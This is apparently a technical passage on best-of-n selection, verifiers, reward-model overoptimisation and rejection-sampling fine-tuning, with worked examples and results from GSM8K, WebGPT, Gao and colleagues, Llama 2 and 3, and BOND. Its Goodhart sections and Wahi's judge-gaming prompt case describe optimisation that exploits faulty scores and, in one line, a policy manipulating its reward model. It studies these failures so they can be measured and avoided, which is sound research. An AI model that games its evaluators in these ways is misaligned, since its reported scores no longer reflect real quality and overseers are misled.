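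In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems, and trained a verifier, a reward model that estimates whether a solution is correct. The reward models described so far estimate whether people would prefer a response. For each test problem, a language model wrote many candidate solutions, and the system kept the one the verifier ranked highest. It solved about 55% of the problems, nearly twice as many as a GPT-3 model trained only on example solutions. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test from the same set.

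With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of candidates per problem increased to about 400, then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a large enough pool will contain wrong solutions that fool the verifier. They used 100 candidates in most of their tests because that gave most of the gain.

They also found that the verifier gained more from additional training data than a model that only learned to imitate solutions. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on synthetic problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5, reached 68.2% on GSM8K. Selecting among its answers with a separate verifier, trained with the 7,000 real practice problems, raised this to 81.5%. In both cases, the gain came from choosing better among answers that the model could already produce.

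OpenAI applied selection to open-ended questions in *WebGPT* (2021), a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited its sources. OpenAI first trained it to imitate people who answered questions with the same browser, then trained a reward model on comparisons of answers. The best system had 175 billion parameters and returned the highest-scoring of 64 answers, as He (2021) reports in a summary of the work. This system used no reinforcement learning. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the forum's highest-voted answers 69%.

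### Measuring quality at many values of n

An appendix to *WebGPT* describes a way to measure how quality changes with n using the same pool of responses for every n. This takes fewer responses and ratings than running best-of-2, best-of-4 and so on separately, with new responses and ratings each time.

Draw M responses to a query, score them with the reward model and have each one rated for true quality. Any n responses from the pool are a fair sample of n draws, so averaging the winner's quality over all possible subsets of size n gives an unbiased estimate, one that would be right on average over many repetitions. There is no need to go through the subsets one at a time. The response ranked i-th from the bottom wins exactly those subsets whose other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its weight is therefore

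C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

For example, four responses listed from lowest to highest score might have human ratings of 3, 5, 6 and 4. Of the six possible pairs, the second response has the higher score in one, the third in two and the fourth in three, so the best-of-2 estimate is (5 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 4) / 6 = 4.83. The estimates are 4.5 for a single draw, 4.5 for best-of-3 and 4 for best-of-4. The best-of-4 estimate depends on only one response, so estimates for n close to M are much noisier than those for small n.

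This method assumes that the quality rating is independent of the random error in the score that made a response win. The assumption fails if a noisy judge supplies both the score and the rating, which can easily happen when the judge is a language model that gives the same response different marks on different runs. Suppose two responses both have a true value of 0, and the judge's mark is off by +1 or −1 at random. The higher of the two marks is +1 three times in four, so the winner appears to be worth 0.5 on average. With 16 such responses, the winner appears to be worth almost 1, although its true value is still 0.

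*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) uses separate marks to select a response and to evaluate it. If the judge has marked every response three times, the program selects a winner using the first two marks and evaluates it with the third. It then repeats this with each of the other two marks held out and averages the three results. The weights for subsets are the same as above, except that tied responses share their weight equally.

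Their main theorem is that, with K marks for each response, an unbiased estimate exists for a procedure that selects on fewer than K marks, but not for one that selects on K or more. The proof considers two responses and a judge who gives only 0 or 1. The average of any statistic computed from K marks is a polynomial of degree at most K in each response's true mean. The true value of selecting on J marks is a polynomial of degree J + 1, so the two can match for every judge only if J is less than K. A researcher who wants to evaluate selection on all K marks can still do so without bias by asking the judge to mark the winner once more.

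Holding out one mark gives an unbiased estimate but can increase the error. For two equally good responses with 100 marks each, its mean squared error is about 3.2 times that of reporting the higher average, which is biased. The increase is much smaller if the procedure selects on only a few of the marks and evaluates on the rest. Shah and Li tested their method only on synthetic scores, and it assumes that repeated marks are independent. If a judge always overrates long answers, every mark contains the same error, so holding one out will not reveal it.

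They also give a small example in which extra judging makes selection worse. Two responses are worth 0 and 0.5, and each mark is either 1 too high or 1 too low. Selecting on one mark gives an average value of 0.375. Selecting on the average of two marks gives 0.344, because the worse response can rank above the better one when its errors cancel out.

### Cost, waiting time and the choice of n

Training takes a lot of compute once, whereas best-of-n takes extra compute on every query. A service that uses best-of-64 generates 63 extra responses per query, which adds up to two million after about 32,000 queries, as many as Ziegler and colleagues used in a training run. The comparison is rough, since a training run also has to compute updates, but for a popular chatbot, training clearly takes less compute overall. Best-of-n suits questions that are few or important, and experiments in which training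 a policy for each reward model would take too long. Scoring uses less compute than generation because it takes one pass per response, while generation takes one pass per token.

The n draws are independent, so a server with spare capacity can generate them at the same time. The user still waits for the longest one. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) also note in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that some draws may have to queue when the server is full, and that a bigger batch can slow down every token.

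A fixed n wastes draws on queries where the first few responses are already about as good as the model can produce. One alternative is to draw one response at a time and stop when a score passes a threshold, which can match the average win rate of best-of-40 with 20.5 draws on average. However, the user has to wait for the draws one after another. Beirami and colleagues also show that the responses move further from the reference model for the same win rate, by 3.02 nats in this case compared with 2.71 for best-of-40. This is because all responses above the threshold are equally acceptable, while best-of-n still favors the better ones.

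Jacobson and colleagues compromise with at most two batches. After the first, the program estimates u for the best response so far, meaning the share of the model's possible responses to this query that would score lower. A second batch of N responses would raise u by an expected

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

If u is 0.9, ten more draws should add 0.038. If u is already 0.98, they should add only 0.002. The program compares this gain with a penalty for the number of responses and the expected wait. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per response and 0.005 per second. With u at 0.9 and a wait of 5 seconds, the total penalty for ten draws is 0.035, slightly less than the gain, so they are worth making. With a wait of 8 seconds, the penalty is 0.05, and the program should stop. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took, since a server that was busy a moment ago is probably still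 busy. It also tries different values of N and picks the one with the largest net gain.

They simulated the method with stored scores from four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three reward models and two sets of queries, and measured the responses and waiting time needed to match best-of-40. When waiting time was not counted, the method needed 10.1% fewer responses. A version given the exact value of u would have needed 25% fewer, so estimating u from a small first batch lost more than half of the possible saving. When a second of waiting counted as much as 100 responses and waiting time grew in proportion to batch size, the method reduced the combined total by 28.2%, against 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured time. When waiting time did not depend on batch size, the method saved almost nothing, because a single large batch was then nearly ideal.

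These tests did not use a live server, and the waiting times came from an assumed distribution. Jacobson and colleagues also disclose that they used language models to write most of the simulation code and did not review all of it line by line.

### Voting instead of scoring

For questions with a short final answer, majority voting, also called self-consistency, can choose among n responses without a reward model. The program extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common one.

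Voting works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most responses are wrong. If 40% of a model's responses reach the right answer and 25% make the most frequent mistake, the vote becomes nearly certain to be right as n grows. If those percentages are swapped, it becomes nearly certain to be wrong. A reliable verifier would succeed in both cases as long as at least one response is right, which happens in 99% of sets of 16 when each response has a 25% chance of being right. An unreliable verifier may do worse than the vote. In the Titanic example, among the answers that name a year, 1912 is more common than the wrong year (0.3 to 0.2, assuming the wrong year is always the same one). With enough draws, voting therefore picks 1912, while best-of-n picks the wrong year.

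The program must also recognize when two answers are the same. It has to count "1912" and "in April 1912" as one answer and ignore the vague reply, "the early 1900s", which would otherwise win with 0.4. Counting doesn't work for summaries or letters, because no two responses will match.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, measured how much small open models could gain from good selection and how much of that gain voting achieves. One of the models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, answered 59.3% of science questions correctly when it took the most probable token at each step, and voting raised this to 64.4%. On GSM8K, voting lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.8%. Random draws from such a small model are often worse than its single most probable answer, and the vote did not make up for that on GSM8K. A perfect selector, which picks a correct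 answer whenever one of the samples contains it, would have reached 80.8% on the science questions and 93.1% on GSM8K.

Part of the loss came from answers that meant the same but looked different. Nguyen and colleagues turned each final answer into a vector that represents its meaning, averaged the vectors and chose the answer closest to the average. This brought the same model to 65.8% on GSM8K. Across five sets of questions, the method averaged 57.0%, against 51.6% for voting. It still favours answers that most samples agree on, so it cannot find a correct answer that is rare and unlike the others. Finding one requires some way to judge each response individually.

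A developer can also combine the two methods by adding up the verifier's estimates for all responses that reach the same answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. If the verifier estimates that three responses giving 1912 have chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 of being correct, and that one response giving 1911 has a chance of 0.9, the totals are 1.5 for 1912 and 0.9 for 1911. The developer would then choose 1912, whereas best-of-n would return 1911 because it has the highest single score.

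## When a higher score means a worse answer (from 2020)

The Titanic example shows what happens when a program selects strongly for a faulty score. Suppose the true quality is 1 for the correct answer B, 0.3 for the vague answer A, −0.5 for the confident wrong answer C and −1 for the off-topic reply D. The average quality of best-of-n is the sum of these values, each weighted by how often best-of-n returns that response.

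| n | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 1.97 | −0.46 |

A second draw helps because it removes most of the off-topic replies and many of the vague ones, which the reward model scores correctly. With more draws, C replaces B more often, so the average quality approaches −0.5 while the score rises towards 2. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

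In this example, training on the same scores gives worse answers on average than best-of-2. At β = 2, the best policy under the KL penalty returns C about as often as best-of-2 does (36% of the time). But it returns the correct answer less often (33% against 39%) and the off-topic reply more often. Its average quality is therefore 0.19 instead of 0.27. Weakening the penalty to β = 1 lowers the quality to 0.06.

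### A test with human judges

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested how much they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the scores stopped being useful. They trained policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties from strong to weak, and asked judges to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Policies that had moved a little way from the starting model wrote better summaries. As the penalties weakened, the judges' approval fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted. Eventually, policies with higher scores wrote summaries that people liked less.

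The researchers published samples from one policy that was 250 nats from the starting model, while their final policies were 14 and 18 nats from it. Best-of-n could never reach 250 nats, because it would need about 10¹⁰⁹ draws per post.

There is also weak evidence, from agreement with human judges, that scores become less reliable as a policy improves. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a judge on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from a model trained only on human examples, but on only 62.3% of pairs from a policy trained on scores. The judges' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the second set of summaries may have been closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

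### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues traced the whole curve for many reward models, using a six-billion-parameter gold reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better, and kept 10,000 pairs for testing. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and used each one to select responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy or to train that policy. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is now obsolete.

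They measured true quality as the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the averages:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficients a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data separately for each method. In both formulas, a produces the rise and b produces the eventual fall.

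For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain peaks at a²/(4b). The caption of the paper's graph of predicted maximum scores gives a/(2b), which is the position of the peak, not its height. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at one standard deviation when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 draws. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats.

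For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain peaks there, at b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is a gain of 1.8 at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20 nats. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues expect it to fail very close to the starting policy. They tried versions without this flaw, but one predicted scores at large divergences much less accurately and another needed an extra coefficient.

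Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is good evidence for the formula, better than its fit to the data used to choose it, although d grew only from 2.4 to 3.2. The researchers also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to small divergences and checked it at larger ones, but they had already seen the data when they chose that formula.

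### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a could be held at one value for every size, while b shrank as the reward model grew. Because b appears inside an exponential, a small change in b moves the peak a long way. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106.

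More training data also helped, once there was enough of it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data was no substitute for collecting more. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the loss on held-out pairs at 0.684, barely below the 0.686 after one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

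The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. The gold scores of both policies peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between learned and gold scores was almost the same, even though a stronger policy might have found the reward model's mistakes sooner. They tested only two sizes, so they could have missed a weak trend.

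Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the responses and to make them worse. A limit of 10 nats, which would be generous for best-of-n, could therefore stop a reinforcement learning run long before response quality peaked. The two methods look more alike when compared by learned score instead of divergence. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in score for the same improvement in quality, but it later reached a higher peak.

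At any given divergence, runs with a KL penalty had higher learned scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, just as stopping the run earlier would have done, so it can still protect a developer who trains for too long. Gao and colleagues switched it off for all their other runs, though they caution that its failure to improve gold scores may depend heavily on the training settings.

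A developer normally has no gold score to plot. They can see the learned score, but it keeps rising after the gold score peaks, and Gao and colleagues found no formula that predicted the learned score well.

### A riddle with a wrong gold score

All these curves are averages over many queries. Gao and colleagues also print the responses that a reward model with 12 million parameters chose for one query, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

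| n | Selected response | Learned score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a sentence about potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The learned score never falls, while the gold score jumps up and down. The last row also shows a mistake by the gold reward model, which scored the sentence about potholes above the answer to the riddle.

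Gao and colleagues call this kind of error the main limitation of their work. Gold scores cannot show it, so the true peak may come earlier than the measured one.

### Why selecting on errors weakens the gain

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four versions of it in 2018, and Gao and colleagues used these to interpret their curves.

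Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error. A response with a very high score probably has above-average quality and also a lucky error. If both follow bell curves, then

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q is the variance of true quality and V_e the variance of the errors. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from the score. That slope equals the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score. The error is independent of quality, so the covariance is just V_q, and the variance of the score is V_q + V_e.

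If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 3 points above average is expected to be 1.5 points better than average. If the errors have three times the variance of quality, the expected improvement is 0.75 points.

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. Random error of this kind reduces the gain from optimisation but cannot turn it into a loss. Since the measured gold scores did fall, either the errors do not follow this simple pattern or another version of Goodhart's law applies.

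Rare but very large errors can make average quality fall as the number of draws grows, even when the errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one response in a thousand receives 10 extra points by mistake. With 100 draws, the pool usually contains no such response, and the winner's quality averages 2.3. With 3,000 draws, the pool nearly always contains at least one, and the average drops to 0.9. Even so, when errors are independent of quality, picking the highest score is never worse on average than taking a single draw, because better responses are still more likely to win. In the Titanic example, quality falls far below its starting value because the largest error belongs to one particular bad answer.

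Extremal Goodhart occurs when a pattern fails outside the range where the reward model learned it. For example, more detail may nearly always improve ordinary responses, but a reward model that has learned this will keep raising the score after the detail has turned into padding. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the fall in their experiments, and so of the coefficient b. They attribute the smaller loss present from the start to random error, and estimate that loss from the difference between a and the slope of the learned score. The experiment does not directly test this division between the two causes.

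Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Careful writers often cite sources, so a reward model may learn to favour citations, but a policy that adds citations does not become more careful. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak for this and warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable ones.

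They also used the formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the value of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during a run. Suppose the developer retrains it k times, and each stage covers a distance of d/k. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × [a − b ln(d/k)] = d(a − b ln d) + b × d × ln k

The extra term contains b but not a, so on this account fresh comparisons correct the extremal errors but don't change the loss from random error. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, which can hold only up to some number of stages because the extra gain would otherwise grow without limit.

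### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data moved the peak outwards, but they had no clean rule for how far. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, K the largest KL divergence the policy may reach, and σ the standard deviation of true quality. They prove that, in a simplified model, no method can achieve more than

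gain = σ × √( 2 × min[ K, ln(1 + 2pM) ] )

The model contains a large set of possible responses whose true qualities are drawn independently from a bell curve. Each response suits a given query with probability p, so p roughly measures how much comparisons made for one query help with another. The proof has two parts, one for each term inside the minimum.

The part about K follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For any penalty strength β, a policy's average gain is at most βK plus β times the logarithm of the average of e^(gain/β) over the reference model's responses. If the gains follow a bell curve, the second term is σ²/(2β). The sum is smallest when β = σ/√(2K), so the average gain is at most σ√(2K). This limit would apply even if every response's true quality were known.

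For the part about M, the data contains at most 2M different responses, since each of the M comparisons involves two. Because the qualities are independent, the data contains no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others brings no gain on average. The best possible policy would pick the response with the highest true quality among those in the data that suit the query, of which there are about 2pM. The highest of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. The 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of choosing a response outside the data.

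Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly with more data. With p = 1, it is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, an increase of 37% for 500 times as much data. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case where the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit for large M and K. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a full ranking. Random mistakes in the labels do not change the form of the result.

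The practical advice is to let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller limit wastes some of the data, and a larger one cannot raise the maximum quality. However, under the formula, quality levels off and never falls. In the constructed case, the reward model's score is exactly the expected quality given the data, so optimising it harder does no harm. The fall seen in experiments must come from the ways trained reward models differ from this ideal.

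### The test with up to 300,000 comparisons

To check the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models, built on Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 queries from a public collection and paired them into 300 comparisons per query. They tested the smaller models on 128 other queries, with 8,192 responses to each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

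For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak (R² = 0.992). Plain ln M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and the difference was not statistically significant. √M and M fitted much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. When the researchers added random mistakes that changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better than its square root, at 0.954 against 0.951.

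The two curves are hard to tell apart because the data cover a short range on a logarithmic scale. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) departs from a straight line in ln M by only about 4% of its total rise. The evidence for the square root comes from the two larger reward models, where √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M when the labels had no added mistakes. The experiments therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than they support the exact formula.

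The number of queries also grew with the number of comparisons, from 2 at M = 600 to 1,000 at M = 300,000. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of queries, and the design cannot separate the two effects. The study used the gold scores to find each peak, so a developer without a gold reward model would probably stop at a different point and gain less.

Aouad and colleagues obtained similar results when they reweighted the 8,192 responses by an exponential of their scores, which imitates the best policy under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy or have people judge the responses, and they leave both tests to future work.

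### The same curve without a reward model

DPO does not use a separate reward model, but the quality of the responses can still rise and then fall. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. They measured the win rate, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference model, the win rate first improved and then declined.

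The smallest model got worse almost immediately, and the largest held up best. With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model produced their best summaries within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. This early decline is hard to attribute to memorising the comparisons, because the model had not seen any of them twice.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic curve in d, fitted about equally well, so the data does not favour either formula.

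Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the weakness already described, that the DPO loss does not control how much probability goes to responses nobody has judged. If one judge prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss is lowest when A and B keep their original ratio of 4 to 3. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.003 satisfy this as well as 0.4 and 0.3, even if almost all the remaining probability goes to D, the off-topic reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the same two judgments would also have no information about D, but with DPO the missing information directly affects the policy's probabilities.

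In a real network, responses share weights, so their probabilities cannot change this freely. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained a small network on a toy problem with three choices at each step and a single comparison. All three methods moved probability to sequences that were not in the data, and both sequences in the comparison became less likely.

The choice of loss made some difference. With DPO, widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the loss. A related method, IPO, sets a target for the gap and penalises the policy for missing it in either direction. IPO policies stayed closer to the reference model, and the largest showed little or no decline.

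### Training, selection and prompting compared

Developers can also raise a score by rewriting the instructions a language model receives with every query. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares this with training and selection. He describes a case from his earlier work in which a program revised a prompt to satisfy an automated judge. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the model became no more precise at finding defects.

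Wahi's comparison uses a worked example with five possible responses and includes no new experiments with language models. The average true quality of the responses starts at 0.31. In one version, two rare, poor responses get scores that are too high. With best-of-n, average quality then rises to 0.68 at about eight draws and falls towards 0.10 as n grows. With an idealised form of training, it rises to 0.67 but has fallen to 0.40 at the strongest setting. With a stand-in for prompting, which can shift the probabilities in only one limited way, it ends at 0.60 because this method cannot concentrate on the rare responses.

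In the other version, the most common response is worthless but has the highest score. Training and selection now reduce quality from the start, and with prompting it falls to 0.04. The limits that help in one version therefore don't help in the other, and the safest method depends on which responses are scored wrongly. Wahi also cites theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selection and related methods, which finds that quality may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

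The KL divergence alone cannot show how large the gap between score and quality is, as Wahi shows with another small example. One policy moves 0.28 nats away from the faulty response and another moves only 0.013 nats towards it, yet the second has the larger gap.

Divergence does limit how much that gap can grow. If the errors, score minus true quality, all lie within a range of width W, the average error can change by at most W × √(KL/2). In the Titanic example, the errors run from −0.3 for the vague answer to 2.5 for the confident wrong one, so W is 2.8. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.573 nats, so the average error can grow by at most 1.50. It grows by 1.08, from 0.38 to 1.46. To use this limit, a developer needs to know W, which requires some measure of quality other than the score.

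## Training on the selected responses (from 2022)

To avoid drawing n responses to every new query, developers can run the selection once on a fixed set of queries and train the model on the winners, so that a single draw later resembles a selected response. This method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing from a convenient distribution and discarding the draws that fail a test. Lambert describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented ways of training on preferences. One round works as follows:

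1. The developers choose the queries. They often reuse those from the earlier training on demonstrations, although this can cause some overfitting.
2. The current model writes n responses to each query.
3. The reward model scores them.
4. A program keeps the highest-scoring response to each query.
5. The model trains on these responses as if people had written them, which raises the probability of each token given the text before it.

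The developers can then start another round with the new model. The loss in step 5 is the average of −ln π(y | x) over the selected responses, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of best-of-n. The model therefore also learns the reward model's mistakes. After perfect training on best-of-4 answers to the Titanic query, a single draw would give the correct year 35% of the time and the confident wrong answer 59% of the time.

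Repeated rounds multiply the effect. If four responses are each the best of four, the best of them is the best of sixteen, so after two rounds of perfect training the model would give the wrong year 97% of the time. Real training falls short of this because it usually uses only one selected response per query, and the model has to generalise from it.

### Best per query or best overall

Lambert compares two selection rules on the same scores. One keeps the highest-scoring response to each query, and the other keeps the five highest-scoring responses in the whole set.

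| Query | Scores of the four responses | Kept as best for the query | Kept among the best five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

The second rule drops query 5 and keeps the runner-up for query 3. This makes sense if query 5's top score of 0.6 means that even its best answer is poor. But comparisons do not determine the overall level of a query's scores. If the reward model added 1 to every score for query 5, the first rule would keep the same five responses, but the second would keep all four responses to query 5 and only one response to any other query. The second rule is safer when a score means the same thing for every query, such as an estimated chance that the answer is correct.

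Lambert also recommends a control run that trains on randomly chosen responses. If the selected responses do not produce a better model than the random ones, the reward model has not added useful information.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

The best-documented uses of this method are in Meta's Llama models, which are now obsolete. *Llama 2* (2023) takes the selection step from work by Bai and colleagues in 2022 and adds training on the selected responses, a combination it calls rejection sampling. Meta released five successive versions of the chat model internally, retraining the reward model as new comparisons arrived each week. The first four versions used only rejection sampling, and the fifth added PPO after it. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, produced the responses, and the smaller models were trained on those selected from its output.

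Meta measured the possible gain as the gap between the highest and the median score among up to 100 responses to a query. The gap grew with the number of responses, because the maximum rose while the median stayed the same. It also depended on the sampling temperature. For a model already trained on scores, the best temperature for 10 to 100 responses was 1.2 to 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent than under the model's own probabilities. The earlier training may have reduced the variety that selection needs.

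Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming verse. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training set. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically drew 10 to 30 responses per query. It ran six rounds, each with training on selected responses and other examples, followed by DPO. Meta saw no gain from rejection sampling on its tests of tool use, so it skipped the method there. In languages other than English, a high temperature made responses more creative but sometimes caused them to mix languages, so Meta used a temperature of 0.6 in the final round. It also checked that responses were in the right language and script before using the reward model to choose among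 them.

Selected responses also needed cleaning. Early rounds produced too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and some of the code contained bugs. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade the code for correctness and style, and at first kept only responses with full marks. This removed mainly the hard queries, so benchmark results fell. Meta then revised the responses to the hardest queries until those responses passed.

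Meta also selected across queries when it pruned the training data. It marked an example as high quality if its reward model score was in the top quarter or if Llama 3 gave it the highest rating. The two measures often disagreed, and keeping examples that passed either one gave the best recall on an internal test, meaning it missed the fewest good examples. It also reduced the reliance on reward model scores, which may not be comparable across queries.

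Lambert's 2026 book still treats rejection sampling as a tool that developers can apply after training on demonstrations, after reinforcement learning, or after training on verifiable rewards. His examples date from 2021 to 2024.

### Replacing the score with its rank

Training only on the winning responses does not use the others, although the reward model has already scored them. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) found that this training barely improved on the reference model. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) found that it moved the policy too far from the reference model for the scores it achieved.

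Amini and colleagues instead train the policy directly towards the best-of-n probabilities. Their objective, which training maximises, is

−KL(π ‖ π_bon) = average over y from π of [ ln π_bon(y | x) − ln π(y | x) ]

Here π_bon(y | x) is the probability that best-of-n returns y, which the section on selection gave as F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. When every response is rare, this is close to n × uⁿ⁻¹ × π_ref(y | x), where u is the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than y. Substituting this gives

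(n − 1) × (average of ln u) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln n

The last term is constant, so it does not affect training. Dividing the rest by n − 1 gives the familiar penalised reward, with ln u in place of the score and β = 1/(n − 1). Imitating best-of-2 therefore corresponds to β = 1, and best-of-16 to β = 1/15. Amini and colleagues prove that the expression without the constant is a lower bound on their objective if u counts only strictly lower scores. Policies trained on the bound did about as well as those trained on the full objective.

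Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues derived the same correspondence at about the same time in *BOND* (2024). They also gave the exact correction for cases where the same response can be drawn twice. For the Titanic query at n = 2, omitting this correction would give the correct answer a probability of 37% instead of 39%, and the confident wrong answer 31% instead of 36%. The correction made little difference in their experiments with longer texts.

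Like best-of-n, u depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. The logarithm also gives differences among bad responses more weight than differences among good ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises ln u by 2.3, while moving from the 90th to the 99th raises it by 0.1. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two properties make the policy less likely to exploit faults in the reward model. But using ranks does not help when the order is wrong, as when the answer with the wrong year scores highest.

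To estimate u for a response, a program draws other responses from the reference model and calculates the fraction that score lower. In their main tests, Amini and colleagues drew 200 per query, once, before training began. In a smaller test, 32 draws worked almost as well. The number of draws doesn't have to match n, which is only a setting in the objective, so training can target best-of-512 with 200 draws per query. But errors in u matter more as n grows. At n = 100, a response with u = 0.99 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with u = 0.98, and 200 draws are too few to distinguish the two reliably.

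### Many rounds of best-of-2

Sessa and colleagues avoid a large n by imitating best-of-2 repeatedly. Ten perfect rounds would amount to best-of-1,024. Their practical version, J-BOND, compares the policy with an anchor, a copy that starts as the reference model and slowly follows the policy. For each query, the anchor writes two responses and the policy writes one. Training then combines two updates:

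- The policy trains on the better of the anchor's two responses as a demonstration.
- The policy's own response gets a reward of −ln 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both of the anchor's responses, and 0 otherwise.

A response of median quality scores below both one time in four, so its average reward is exactly ln 0.5, or about −0.69. For other responses, the average only approximates ln u.

Training on the demonstrations reduces KL(π_bon ‖ π), which penalises the policy for missing responses that best-of-n would return. Used alone, this can leave the policy too spread out. Training on the rewards reduces KL(π ‖ π_bon), which penalises responses that best-of-n would rarely return, and can make the policy too narrow if used alone. In a summarisation test at n = 8, an equal mix of the two brought the policy close to best-of-8 on both measures.

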